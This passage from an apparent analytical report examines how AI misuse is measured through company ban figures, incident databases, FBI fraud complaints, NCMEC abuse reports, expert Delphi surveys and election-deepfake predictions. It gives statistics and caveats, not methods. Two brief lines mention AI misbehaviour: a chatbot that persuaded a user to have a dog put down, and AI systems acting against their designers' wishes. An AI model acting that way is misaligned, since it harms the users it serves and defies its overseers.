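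Even with a representative log, researchers would have to agree on what to count. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had AI models label WildChat conversations for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. When two leading models were given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, their labels for whether it was present differed in about 47 of every 1,000 conversations. With a definition more than 300 lines long, the labels differed in 1.5 of every 1,000. If only a few conversations in 1,000 contain harassment, the labels based on the short definition differed in far more conversations than contain it.

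A detailed definition makes the labels consistent but not necessarily correct, since two models can apply a bad rule in the same way. Berlin and Swanda usefully distinguish harmful intent from harmful content. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the model refuses, while someone who asks for a summary of a forum may receive abusive material without wanting it. A researcher measuring how many people attempt misuse should count the first user, but one measuring how often safeguards fail should check whether the model produced harmful content.

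### What companies would have to publish

Calculating a usable base rate requires a denominator, so Anthropic could publish the number of active accounts and conversations alongside its bans. It could also say how many of the banned accounts appeared to belong to the same operators. Even rough figures are hard to find at present. For the European Union, Anthropic says only that its average number of monthly users is "well below" 45 million, the level at which stricter rules apply.

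The company would also have to divide the total into categories with published definitions, separating fraud from spam and both from use in an unsupported country. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that the template European law sets for online platforms already requires figures by type of content and information about automated moderation. But Anthropic's European report covers only the parts of Claude.ai to which the law applies, and the company says the format doesn't always suit a service like its own. A chatbot company would need a template that distinguishes attempts the model refused from those it helped with.

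For each category, outsiders would need to know how often the classifier raises false alarms, how much misuse it misses, and how the company measured both. They would also need to know when the company changed a rule or a classifier, so that they don't mistake better detection for more misuse. Companies can publish these figures for common misuses without telling offenders how to avoid detection. For very rare misuses, they may have to give a wide range, along with the number of cases that specialists confirmed.

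OpenAI showed that a company can publish a rate for a harm, though not one that is misuse, when it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) repeats the company's warning that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result for such rare events. It also notes that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to 60% during 2024 and 2025, which made its figures a less reliable guide to chatbot users as a whole.

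Even complete figures from every company would leave out people who run modified open-weight models at home. A fall in fraud on ChatGPT and Claude could therefore mean that scammers gave up or that they downloaded models no one monitors. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched seven directories of AI tools for services built on models without the usual restrictions, and found 188 applications that used 543 such models. These totals don't measure how many people use each application. Companies that host open models could report misuse on their own servers, and websites that distribute modified versions could publish download numbers.

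## What incident databases and crime reports show

Public records of harm can include misuse that no AI company sees, but a case enters them only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and reports it.

### How a news story becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected cases of harm and near misses since November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review submissions and number each incident. The numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The database gained fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 but 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited on Globaia's website.

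Incidents in the database can involve very different amounts of harm. Hoffmann (2025) explains in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that some incidents are single events, while others are news stories that combine many related cases. In 2026, the database listed two Florida scams as separate incidents. In each, someone sent the owners of a missing dog an AI-generated picture of it and asked them to pay a vet's bill. A Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people is listed as only one incident, so it adds half as much to the incident count as the two dog scams.

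The totals also depend on what the editors have been researching. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. Scams and impersonation made up 27, political influence operations 25, and sexual images 12. Many of the rest, such as robotaxi accidents and court filings with invented citations, were not misuse.

Fourteen of the 25 political incidents concerned Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and looked for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. Without the Kosovo incidents, the political group would have had 11, well under half the number of scams. Atherton's search recorded cases that few people outside Kosovo would otherwise have heard of, but it also shows that what one editor chooses to look for can change a ranking. Atherton warns readers not to treat the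 groups as measures of frequency.

Comparing one period with another has similar problems. The later batch was 37% larger than the 108 new incidents Atherton counted in the three months to January 2026, but it included old cases, such as a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023.

### Counting the news automatically

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on software to select cases. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

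1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event.
2. Language models examine about 1,000 AI-related events a day. They label an event an incident if AI led to actual harm, a hazard if it plausibly could, and otherwise unrelated.
3. The models label the individual articles too, and the event takes the label that most of its articles receive.
4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

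The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A crime that returns to the news after an arrest and again at the trial could therefore be counted several times, while a scam reported in a single article is counted once. News coverage thus affects both whether a case is counted and how many times.

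By mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards, many of which had nothing to do with misuse. Of ten entries dated November 10, three described fraud, including a British man's use of ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. The others included job cuts at an airline, a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. Four of the ten were hazards rather than incidents. Another entry in the monitor, labeled an incident, is an anonymous, unverified story about a company that replaced most of its programmers with an AI model.

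The World Internet Conference counted about 2,700 entries for 2024, 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026, or about 7, 13, and 19 a day. It warns that growth in these records is not the same as growth in actual incidents. The OECD switched from older software to language models in November 2024 and has been relabeling earlier entries since, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 may not be fully comparable.

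The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Journalists now write far more about AI, which may explain some of the growth in recorded incidents. But the falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

These data are better suited to measuring attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* does this by sorting the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracking how each theme's share of the coverage changes. A researcher could use such figures to test whether deepfakes reduce coverage of other misuses, but would need another source to find out which misuses deserved more coverage.

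### What 499 incidents have in common

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. Malicious use appeared in 198 incidents, or 40%. Problems with how developers collected and used data were the next most common, appearing in 86, and false statements by a model appeared in 56.

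Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a fake video. In contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most victims were users. Who is harmed matters for prevention, because a warning inside an image generator never reaches the person in the image. The victim is also usually not the company's customer, which helps explain why the company's own records contain so little about harm.

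The case counts for each category are much less reliable. The researchers recorded 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft, 95 of political manipulation, 52 of financial loss, 46 of sexualization, 11 of cyberattacks and only four of cheating or plagiarism. Li and colleagues point out that people hide forbidden uses of AI at school and work, so these uses may be common but rarely reported. They also suspect that news outlets overreport deepfake impersonation because it is sensational and easy to understand, and they call their own data "likely not representative" of real-world harms.

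Political manipulation is therefore not necessarily almost twice as common as financial loss. A fake video of a president is public, and journalists already follow the president. Someone who has lost her savings to a fake investment adviser has to come forward, and her story resembles many that newspapers have already printed. Similarly, people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment recalled famous names more easily.

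Some of the recorded harms may never have happened, because the researchers assumed the worst case when a report left the outcome unclear. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers treated this as the wrong decision. Assuming the worst is a reasonable way to study what could go wrong, but it makes the numbers less useful for measuring damage.

The bias toward striking cases also affects reported trends. According to TIME, reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022, more than reports of any other kind. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Deepfake tools became cheaper and better in those years, so much of the growth is probably real. But editors also became more interested in deepfakes during that time, so it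 is impossible to tell from news reports how much.

### Fraud in the FBI's figures

Victims can report crimes to the police whether or not the press covers them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) draws on complaints that people file with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), this was the first of the center's annual reports in 25 years to have a section on AI.

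The table combines figures from the FBI's report, as cited by SecureWorld, PYMNTS (*FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*) and iTnews (*AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*).

| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | All internet crime | AI-related | AI-related share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
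| Average loss per complaint | about $20,700 | about $39,900 | |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

The FBI received about 61 AI-related complaints a day, so it received more in an average half-day than the number of scams the AI Incident Database added in three months of 2026. Most of these cases were probably too ordinary for a news story, even though the average victim lost more than many people earn in half a year. The gap does not mean that the database's editors overlooked thousands of newsworthy crimes.

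AI-related complaints involved almost twice the average loss, but this doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scammer can steal, because about 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. The $893 million is the whole loss in the AI-related complaints, so the part that AI added, the marginal risk discussed earlier, is probably smaller.

The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews. That is likely, because many victims never file a complaint or can't tell whether a scammer used AI. SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling," but it may not be a strict minimum for fraud committed with AI. Scammers often promise profits from a nonexistent "AI trading platform," which they can do without using AI, and the FBI's total may include such cases.

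AI is a tool that can be used in many types of crime, so it makes little sense to rank it against the FBI's other categories. IC3 lists losses of $929 million from romance scams and $798 million from impersonation of government officials. The AI-related total falls between the two, but losses from a romance scam that uses a cloned voice may count toward both the romance and AI totals. It is more useful to look at who lost the money. AARP, an American organization for older people, reports that older adults accounted for $352 million, or 39%, of the AI-related losses.

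The US Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own reports, put investment-scam losses in 2025 at $7.9 billion, close to the FBI's figure. The agreement gives some confidence in the general size of the problem, but adding the two totals could count some losses twice, since people can report the same loss to both agencies.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarizes a Consumer Federation of America estimate that tries to include unreported losses. The estimated losses are $148.2 billion for all online crime and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times what people reported to the FBI, so the AI estimate appears to be the FBI's AI figure multiplied by the same factor used for other online crime. That would be right only if victims of AI-enabled fraud report it as often as other victims do, which nobody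 has established. beSpacific also says AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, although the FBI's AI-related losses appear to be part of its overall total.

An estimate that accounts for unreported fraud can be a useful reminder of how many victims don't report it, but it should be kept separate from reported losses, as should forecasts from companies that sell fraud detection. A chart that put the FBI's $893 million in reported losses for 2025 next to a projection for 2027 would show enormous growth even if fraud had stayed the same.

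### A million reports from one company

American companies must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025. Of these, 1.5 million had some connection to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Offenders' use of AI may not have grown as much as the number of AI-related reports, which rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025.

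More than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning the data it planned to train its AI models on. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, explains that the company compared files with a database of known images of real victims and removed the matches before training. An Amazon spokesperson said none of the reports involved AI-generated material. The company had set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives."

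Most of the apparent sharp rise in AI-related abuse therefore came from one company, Amazon, trying to keep illegal images out of its models. Some of the files may not have shown abuse. Those that did were evidence of terrible crimes, but not of anyone misusing AI. The police could do little with the reports because Amazon gave no information about where the files came from.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the remaining reports.

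| What the reports involved, excluding Amazon's | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without written prompts | more than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and written prompts | more than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Abuse material in AI training data | more than 12,000 |
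| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| A connection to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | more than 133,000 |

The first three rows total 182,000 reports, about 12% of the 1.5 million. NCMEC describes these reports as involving offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. The count is uncertain, and would be about 315,000 if every unclear report belonged in those rows.

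The 7,000 reports in the third row still understate the problem. One report can contain many files, and an offender who alters an existing picture of abuse harms a real child again. Since 2023, NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material, and it knows of more than 275 identified victims. The center also hears of teenagers who use "nudify" apps on pictures of classmates, and many such cases may never reach it.

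### How the number was misread

Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies reporting to NCMEC could tick the same "Generative AI" box for an image that a model had made, a user's written request, or an old photograph found in training data. Unless the company added an explanation, these reports looked alike.

In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, none of which involved AI-generated material, so the headline did not apply to at least 78% of the total. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading at an alarming rate. The public learned the correct explanation only in January 2026, from the Bloomberg investigation.

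This episode resembles the availability cascades described earlier, in which a claim gains credibility through repetition. People had good reason to believe the claim, which came from the organization that collects the reports and appeared in a respected newspaper. Pfefferkorn blames NCMEC for designing an ambiguous form and not explaining the numbers, and Amazon for not clearing up the matter when a few sentences would have been enough. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed reporting system but could only pass on what companies chose to tell it.

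The correction may have gone too far. An NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes," and Pfefferkorn concluded that few reports concerned AI-generated abuse material. But even without Amazon, there had been 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. In March, two months after the letter, NCMEC published a breakdown that lists about 330,000 for the full year. That is roughly five times the total for 2024, so legislators reassured by the letter would have had reason to worry again.

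### More reports without more abuse

AI companies' own figures are rising too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, about 69% more than the roughly 75,000 Pfefferkorn gives for the same months of 2025.

As with Anthropic's account bans, more users and better detection could explain the rise. If OpenAI had 30% more users than a year earlier and caught a 30% larger share of their offenses, reports would have risen by 69% with no change in the share of users who offended.

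Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 (84%) were matches with known abuse material. These matches show that people uploaded existing images to Anthropic's services, not that they used Claude to make new ones. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material not yet in the databases. Improving that classifier would increase the number of reports while making children slightly safer.

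OpenAI made more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but this doesn't show that its products are more dangerous. The companies differ in how many users they have and what their products can do with images. They also look for abuse in different ways, and a company that stopped looking would report the fewest cases.

New laws can increase the number of reports, as better detection does. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after Congress made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the rise directly to the law and says it now has a more realistic picture of the crime. A single company's decision can also change the total, as Amazon's did, because five companies sent more than three-quarters of the reports NCMEC received in 2025.

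### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons are safest within one source that collects all its cases in the same way. In the FBI's data, reported losses from investment scams are about nine times those from romance scams. Embarrassment may make romance scam victims less willing to complain, but the order would reverse only if the share of losses they report were less than about a ninth of the share investment scam victims report. A small difference, such as the one between romance scams and impersonation of officials, could easily disappear if one group reported slightly more often.

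Comparisons over time within one source can also work if the rules stay the same and the number of people who could appear in the data is known. An AI company that improves its classifier could run the old version alongside the new one for a few months. The FBI could ask every fraud complainant the same questions about what the scammer sent, instead of relying on people to mention AI.

Comparing different misuses across sources is much harder. NCMEC's 182,000 reports are about eight times the FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints, but that does not mean AI-generated child abuse material is eight times as common as AI-enabled fraud. Companies submitted more than 99% of the reports NCMEC received. Many use automatic scanners, and American companies are legally required to report what they find. The FBI's figures depend on victims realizing they were cheated, suspecting that AI was involved and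 filing a complaint. If banks and messaging services had to report every suspected scam, the fraud count could be many times higher even if the number of victims stayed the same.

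## How expert priorities compare with recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks that developers mention, the risks that researchers list and the harms reported in the news into the same categories. It compares each category's share of each source, since raw counts from different sources are hard to compare. It concludes that developers and researchers both pay little attention to fraud and manipulation, though these harms are common.

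### Three lists, one set of categories

The risks described by developers came from model cards on Hugging Face. A model card is a short document, often published with a model, that describes what the model does and where it falls short. Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 cards in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse, which only 14% had. They then used a language model to pick out each risk mentioned in these sections and assign it to one of seven categories.

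The comparison uses the MIT Risk Repository for researchers' views and the AI Incident Database for actual harm. The repository listed 967 risks from 43 published frameworks at the time, and the database held 869 incidents in January 2025. The first row of the table combines two of the seven categories.

| Category | Recorded incidents | Risks listed by researchers | Risks mentioned by developers |
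| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, toxic content and technical failures | 51% | about 40% | 81% |
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | under 2% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of autonomy | 2% | 7% | under 1% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of all incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence made up 7%. These two groups account for nearly all the recorded malicious use. Cyberattacks and weapons also count as malicious use but rarely appear in the record.

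The fraud group also includes sexual images, so some of the 15% are probably sexual deepfakes. The misinformation category covers false statements that AI systems make or spread inadvertently, so much of the 13% is probably not misuse. Deliberate propaganda counts as malicious use.

### How much the gaps prove

A list of risks is a poor measure of how much effort goes into addressing each one. A home-safety leaflet may give one line each to fires, gas leaks and falls without neglecting falls, although they are far more common. The MIT repository also lists things that could go wrong, so there is no reason to expect the share of entries on each harm to match how often that harm occurs.

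Differences in labeling could also explain much of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents. People sorted the repository's risks by hand, but a language model sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the repository, it put 32 risks under malicious use that people had put elsewhere, about 3% of the total. Rao and colleagues considered many of these choices defensible because the categories overlap. If the model did the same with about 3% of incidents, and seldom left out incidents that people would have put under malicious use, that would account for more than half of the gap.

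Researchers look quite attentive to misuse when we count the papers that mention each category of risk. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) note in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that 71% of the papers behind a version of the same repository mention malicious use, the third most common category. Misinformation is last of the seven, at 46%. Because misinformation ranks low by both measures, the case that researchers underrate it is stronger than the case that they underrate misuse.

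The gap for developers is much larger. One reason to doubt it is that 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, and about 53,000 cards still had the blank template where developers are meant to describe the risks. Rao and colleagues included copied risks in the comparison, so a few popular cards could have had a large influence. However, they report that malicious use makes up 4% of their catalog of 2,863 distinct risks, so copying alone doesn't seem to explain the low share. The share was even lower in 2022, at about a quarter of its 2024 level.

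News coverage could also distort the comparison, because journalists may be more interested in a deepfake than in a faulty translation. If misuse incidents were about 1.4 times as likely as others to enter the database, their true share would be 17%, the same as in the researchers' list. The true share would match the developers' 4% only if misuse incidents were nearly seven times as likely to enter. Journalists' preferences could easily explain the gap between the database and the researchers' list, but they would have to be very strong to explain the gap with the developers' list.

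The developers' gap is probably real, but it concerns model cards, which developers mostly use to warn other programmers where a model will fail. Someone who publishes a model that transcribes Finnish speech has little reason to discuss fraud there. The large AI companies set out their views on misuse in safety frameworks and other documents, where it is one of the main subjects, so the 4% is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

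The Hugging Face card for one text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces." That could refer to romance scams, sexual deepfakes or fake election videos, and it doesn't help people who build on the model prevent any of them.

### What researchers publish

Published papers are closer to a measure of effort, because each one takes time to produce. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. The number of papers related to AI safety rose from about 600 a year to more than 2,000. Misuse came third among the safety topics, with substantially fewer papers than either unreliable information or discrimination and hate speech.

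This suggests that fear of terrorists does not dominate academic AI research. But the count can't show whether common misuses get less attention than rare ones. Chalkidis and Søgaard defined misuse mainly as child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Their published list of search terms has no word for fraud, scams or impersonation, and it groups disinformation with factual errors, so they might not have counted a paper on detecting cloned voices as misuse research. They also had too many papers to check the results by hand, so they trust the general trends more than the exact numbers.

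In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five large AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI that these institutions published between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors.

A search for "misinformation," "disinformation," "spam" and "phishing" found the equivalent of 53 university papers and 8 company papers, or about 1.5% of the universities' output and 0.5% of the companies'. This search also had no terms for scams, impersonation or deepfakes. Strauss and colleagues gave no comparable count for biological weapons or cyberattacks, so their figures don't show that the companies preferred to study rarer misuses.

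A company can also work on a problem without publishing anything about it. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating or filtering content, yet Anthropic alone banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. One possible reason is that publishing the details of a fraud filter could help fraudsters get around it. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid publicizing problems that could bring lawsuits or put off customers. Either motive would lead to few papers, so counting papers can't distinguish between them.

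Strauss and colleagues also complain that when AI companies disclose risks, they concentrate almost exclusively on malicious use and ignore harm from ordinary commercial uses, such as chatbots designed to be addictive. This seems to contradict the complaint about model cards, but both can be right. Strauss and colleagues are describing a few large companies' reports on how people abuse their products, while the other complaint is about thousands of cards by many different developers. Neither study supports the broad claim that developers neglect misuse.

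A better test would apply the same method to several misuses. Researchers could search one collection of papers for work on phishing, cloned voices, sexual deepfakes and dangerous pathogens, then read a sample of the collection to estimate how many relevant papers the search had missed. The counts would still leave out unpublished work, but they could be compared across misuses.

### What the news covers

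The press gives misuse much attention. Allaham and colleagues examined 12,385 articles about harm from AI that 105 news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort the harms into the same seven categories. An article could fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Country | Articles | Malicious use | Misinformation | Social, economic and environmental harm |
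| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 7,983 | 31% | 20% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 38% | 18% | 37% |
| India | 1,255 | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Australia | 561 | 39% | 22% | 35% |
| Israel | 266 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| South Africa | 206 | 33% | 19% | 45% |

Malicious use appeared in 33% of the articles, second only to social, economic and environmental harm at 36%. It was the most common category in Britain, India, Australia and Israel. The differences between countries partly reflect which sites the researchers could read. They could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, because many were behind paywalls or no longer online, and the South African sample came from just three sites.

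The search terms may have raised the share for misuse. They included "deepfake" and "autonomous weapon," but nothing specific to fraud. A story about a fake video of a politician was therefore more likely to enter the sample than one about a pensioner who lost money to an email written by a chatbot, unless the pensioner's story used a term such as "artificial intelligence."

Much of the misuse coverage in the United States was about politics, and the threat it described was usually a political opponent. Malicious use appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36% of those from left-wing ones. Some right-wing outlets accused the government of using AI to promote left-wing views, while left-wing outlets worried about far-right conspiracy theories. Allaham and colleagues found very few articles in left-wing outlets about AI giving terrorists advice on biological weapons.

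The study gives no separate figures for fraud, propaganda and weapons, so it can't show which misuses the press exaggerates. Misuse is prominent in both news coverage and incident records, but this is weak evidence that it is common, because most entries in the incident database began as news stories.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked experts directly how much harm they expected. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

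For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each was over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm could mean up to a million deaths or a loss of up to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy across a whole civilization.

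The table shows the five risks that experts rated most severe on average, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The experts assumed "business as usual," in which companies and governments continue their current practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks.

| Risk | Average severity | Average probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
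| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order within this group means little, because the averages differ by only 0.05. Only the cyberattacks and weapons category consists entirely of misuse. Dangerous capabilities could do harm through misuse, accidents, or an AI system acting against its designers' wishes.

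The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They gave lower estimates when asked to assume that organizations would take practical, affordable precautions. The estimate for cyberattacks and weapons fell from 21% to 12%, but no estimate fell below 5%.

These numbers are less dire than they sound, because a risk can count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some risks already did more damage than that each year. This implies that many small losses can add up to a catastrophe. The Consumer Federation of America's rough estimate for AI-enabled fraud in the United States was $6.3 billion a year. Five years at that rate would cost about $32 billion in the United States alone, so fraud worldwide might pass $100 billion without any single disaster. Two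 experts could therefore both answer "10%" when one has fraud in mind and the other a plague.

The percentages are averages of personal beliefs. Nobody has observed enough comparable five-year periods to calculate how often such catastrophes occur, and Saeri and colleagues say their figures are not "calibrated real-world frequencies." The way they chose participants may have raised the estimates. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people with trackable invitations took part. Participants assessed only the risks they said they knew about, and people often choose a field because they think its problems are serious.

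Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Saeri and colleagues report that their averages are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. This is only mildly reassuring, since a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance also differ by a factor of ten.

Combining the 18 probabilities as if the risks were independent would also be a mistake, because a single event, such as a cyberattack, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, this method would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but the experts were not asked to estimate that overall chance.

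### Severity and frequency side by side

The survey and the incident study used versions of the same categories, so their results can be compared. The survey also let each expert choose three main concerns from the whole list, including risks outside their field.

| Misuse or related risk | Share of recorded incidents | Experts' view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 15% | Not in the top five for severity or concern |
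| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 7% | A main concern for 22%, third on the list |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Close to zero | Among the most severe; a main concern for 27%, first on the list |
| Misinformation, mostly unintended | 13% | False information fifth for severity |

The experts' priorities on fraud and weapons differ from the recorded harms, but the experts were judging how bad the harm could become by 2030, while the database counts what journalists had already reported. They did consider fraud, and rated the finance sector as highly vulnerable to it.

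False information is prominent in both rankings, which shows that the same harm can be both frequent and severe. The experts gave it a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, well below the 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, but rated its average severity nearly the same. They must therefore have thought moderate or severe harm was more likely from false information than from those threats.

That near tie also shows a weakness in the severity score. Moving from "severe" to "catastrophic" adds one point, the same as moving from "negligible" to the next level, even though it represents a far larger increase in damage. The average score therefore greatly understates how much the probability of catastrophe contributes to expected harm.

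Even that probability isn't enough to determine whether weapons or fraud should come first. If every catastrophe cost $100 billion, the expected loss from a 21% chance of one would be $21 billion over five years, less than the $32 billion from fraud in the earlier calculation. If a typical catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $210 billion. The survey put both amounts in the same top level, so the experts' answers don't show which they had in mind.

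Salience may have influenced which risks the experts chose as their main concerns. They ranked overreliance on AI eighth among their concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's field may have been more salient, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale left out. If salience was the reason, it led experts to prioritize a familiar, everyday problem over more catastrophic ones.

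The survey included no question about which risks would be cheapest to reduce, so its results can't show where additional money would do the most good. Some of its forecasts will be testable by late 2030, when researchers should have five more years of data on fraud and cybercrime losses. If the experts greatly overestimated the harms that can be measured, there will be less reason to trust their estimates for unprecedented attacks.

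## Election deepfakes: predictions and outcomes

Unlike most predictions about AI misuse, those about election deepfakes could be checked by a set date. Countries with more than half of the world's population held major elections in 2024, and officials, companies and researchers had predicted how AI would affect the voting.

### What people predicted for 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked global risks after surveying about 1,500 experts. It called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and warned that AI was amplifying distorted information "that could destabilize societies." Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan quote these conclusions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

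In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that people would almost certainly use language models to fabricate content, and that deepfake campaigns would probably become more advanced before the next general election. In the United States, many people expected 2024 to be the "first AI election," according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, and intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign propagandists who were already experimenting with it.

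In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference. They warned that deceptive AI content could mislead the public "in ways that jeopardize the integrity of electoral processes," and promised to work on detecting and responding to it. The accord covered convincing fakes of candidates and officials, and false information about how to vote. Its definition required deception, which excluded content such as an obviously artificial cartoon of a candidate.

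A warning about election deepfakes may mean that there will be many of them, that they will deceive voters, or that they will change who wins. The British agency predicted more and better fakes, but did not predict that they would change the result. The companies said only that deception could do damage. The World Economic Forum's ranking is the hardest to check, because it averaged opinions about how severe all kinds of misinformation would be over two years. In January 2025, after most of the elections, the forum again ranked misinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years.

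In October 2023, before the voting began, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people were too worried about generative AI making false content more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They said that false content was already plentiful and that most people saw little of it. They added that propagandists could already make convincing fakes with ordinary editing software, and that there was little evidence that tailoring political messages made them much more persuasive.

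Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that the hard part of an influence operation is getting people to see the message, and that AI does not make this easier. In June 2024, Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos questioned whether realism mattered at all. He told CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024) that successful operations rarely change people's minds with convincing fakes. He said the people running them instead agree with what their targets already believe, flatter them, and then try to use their loyalty.

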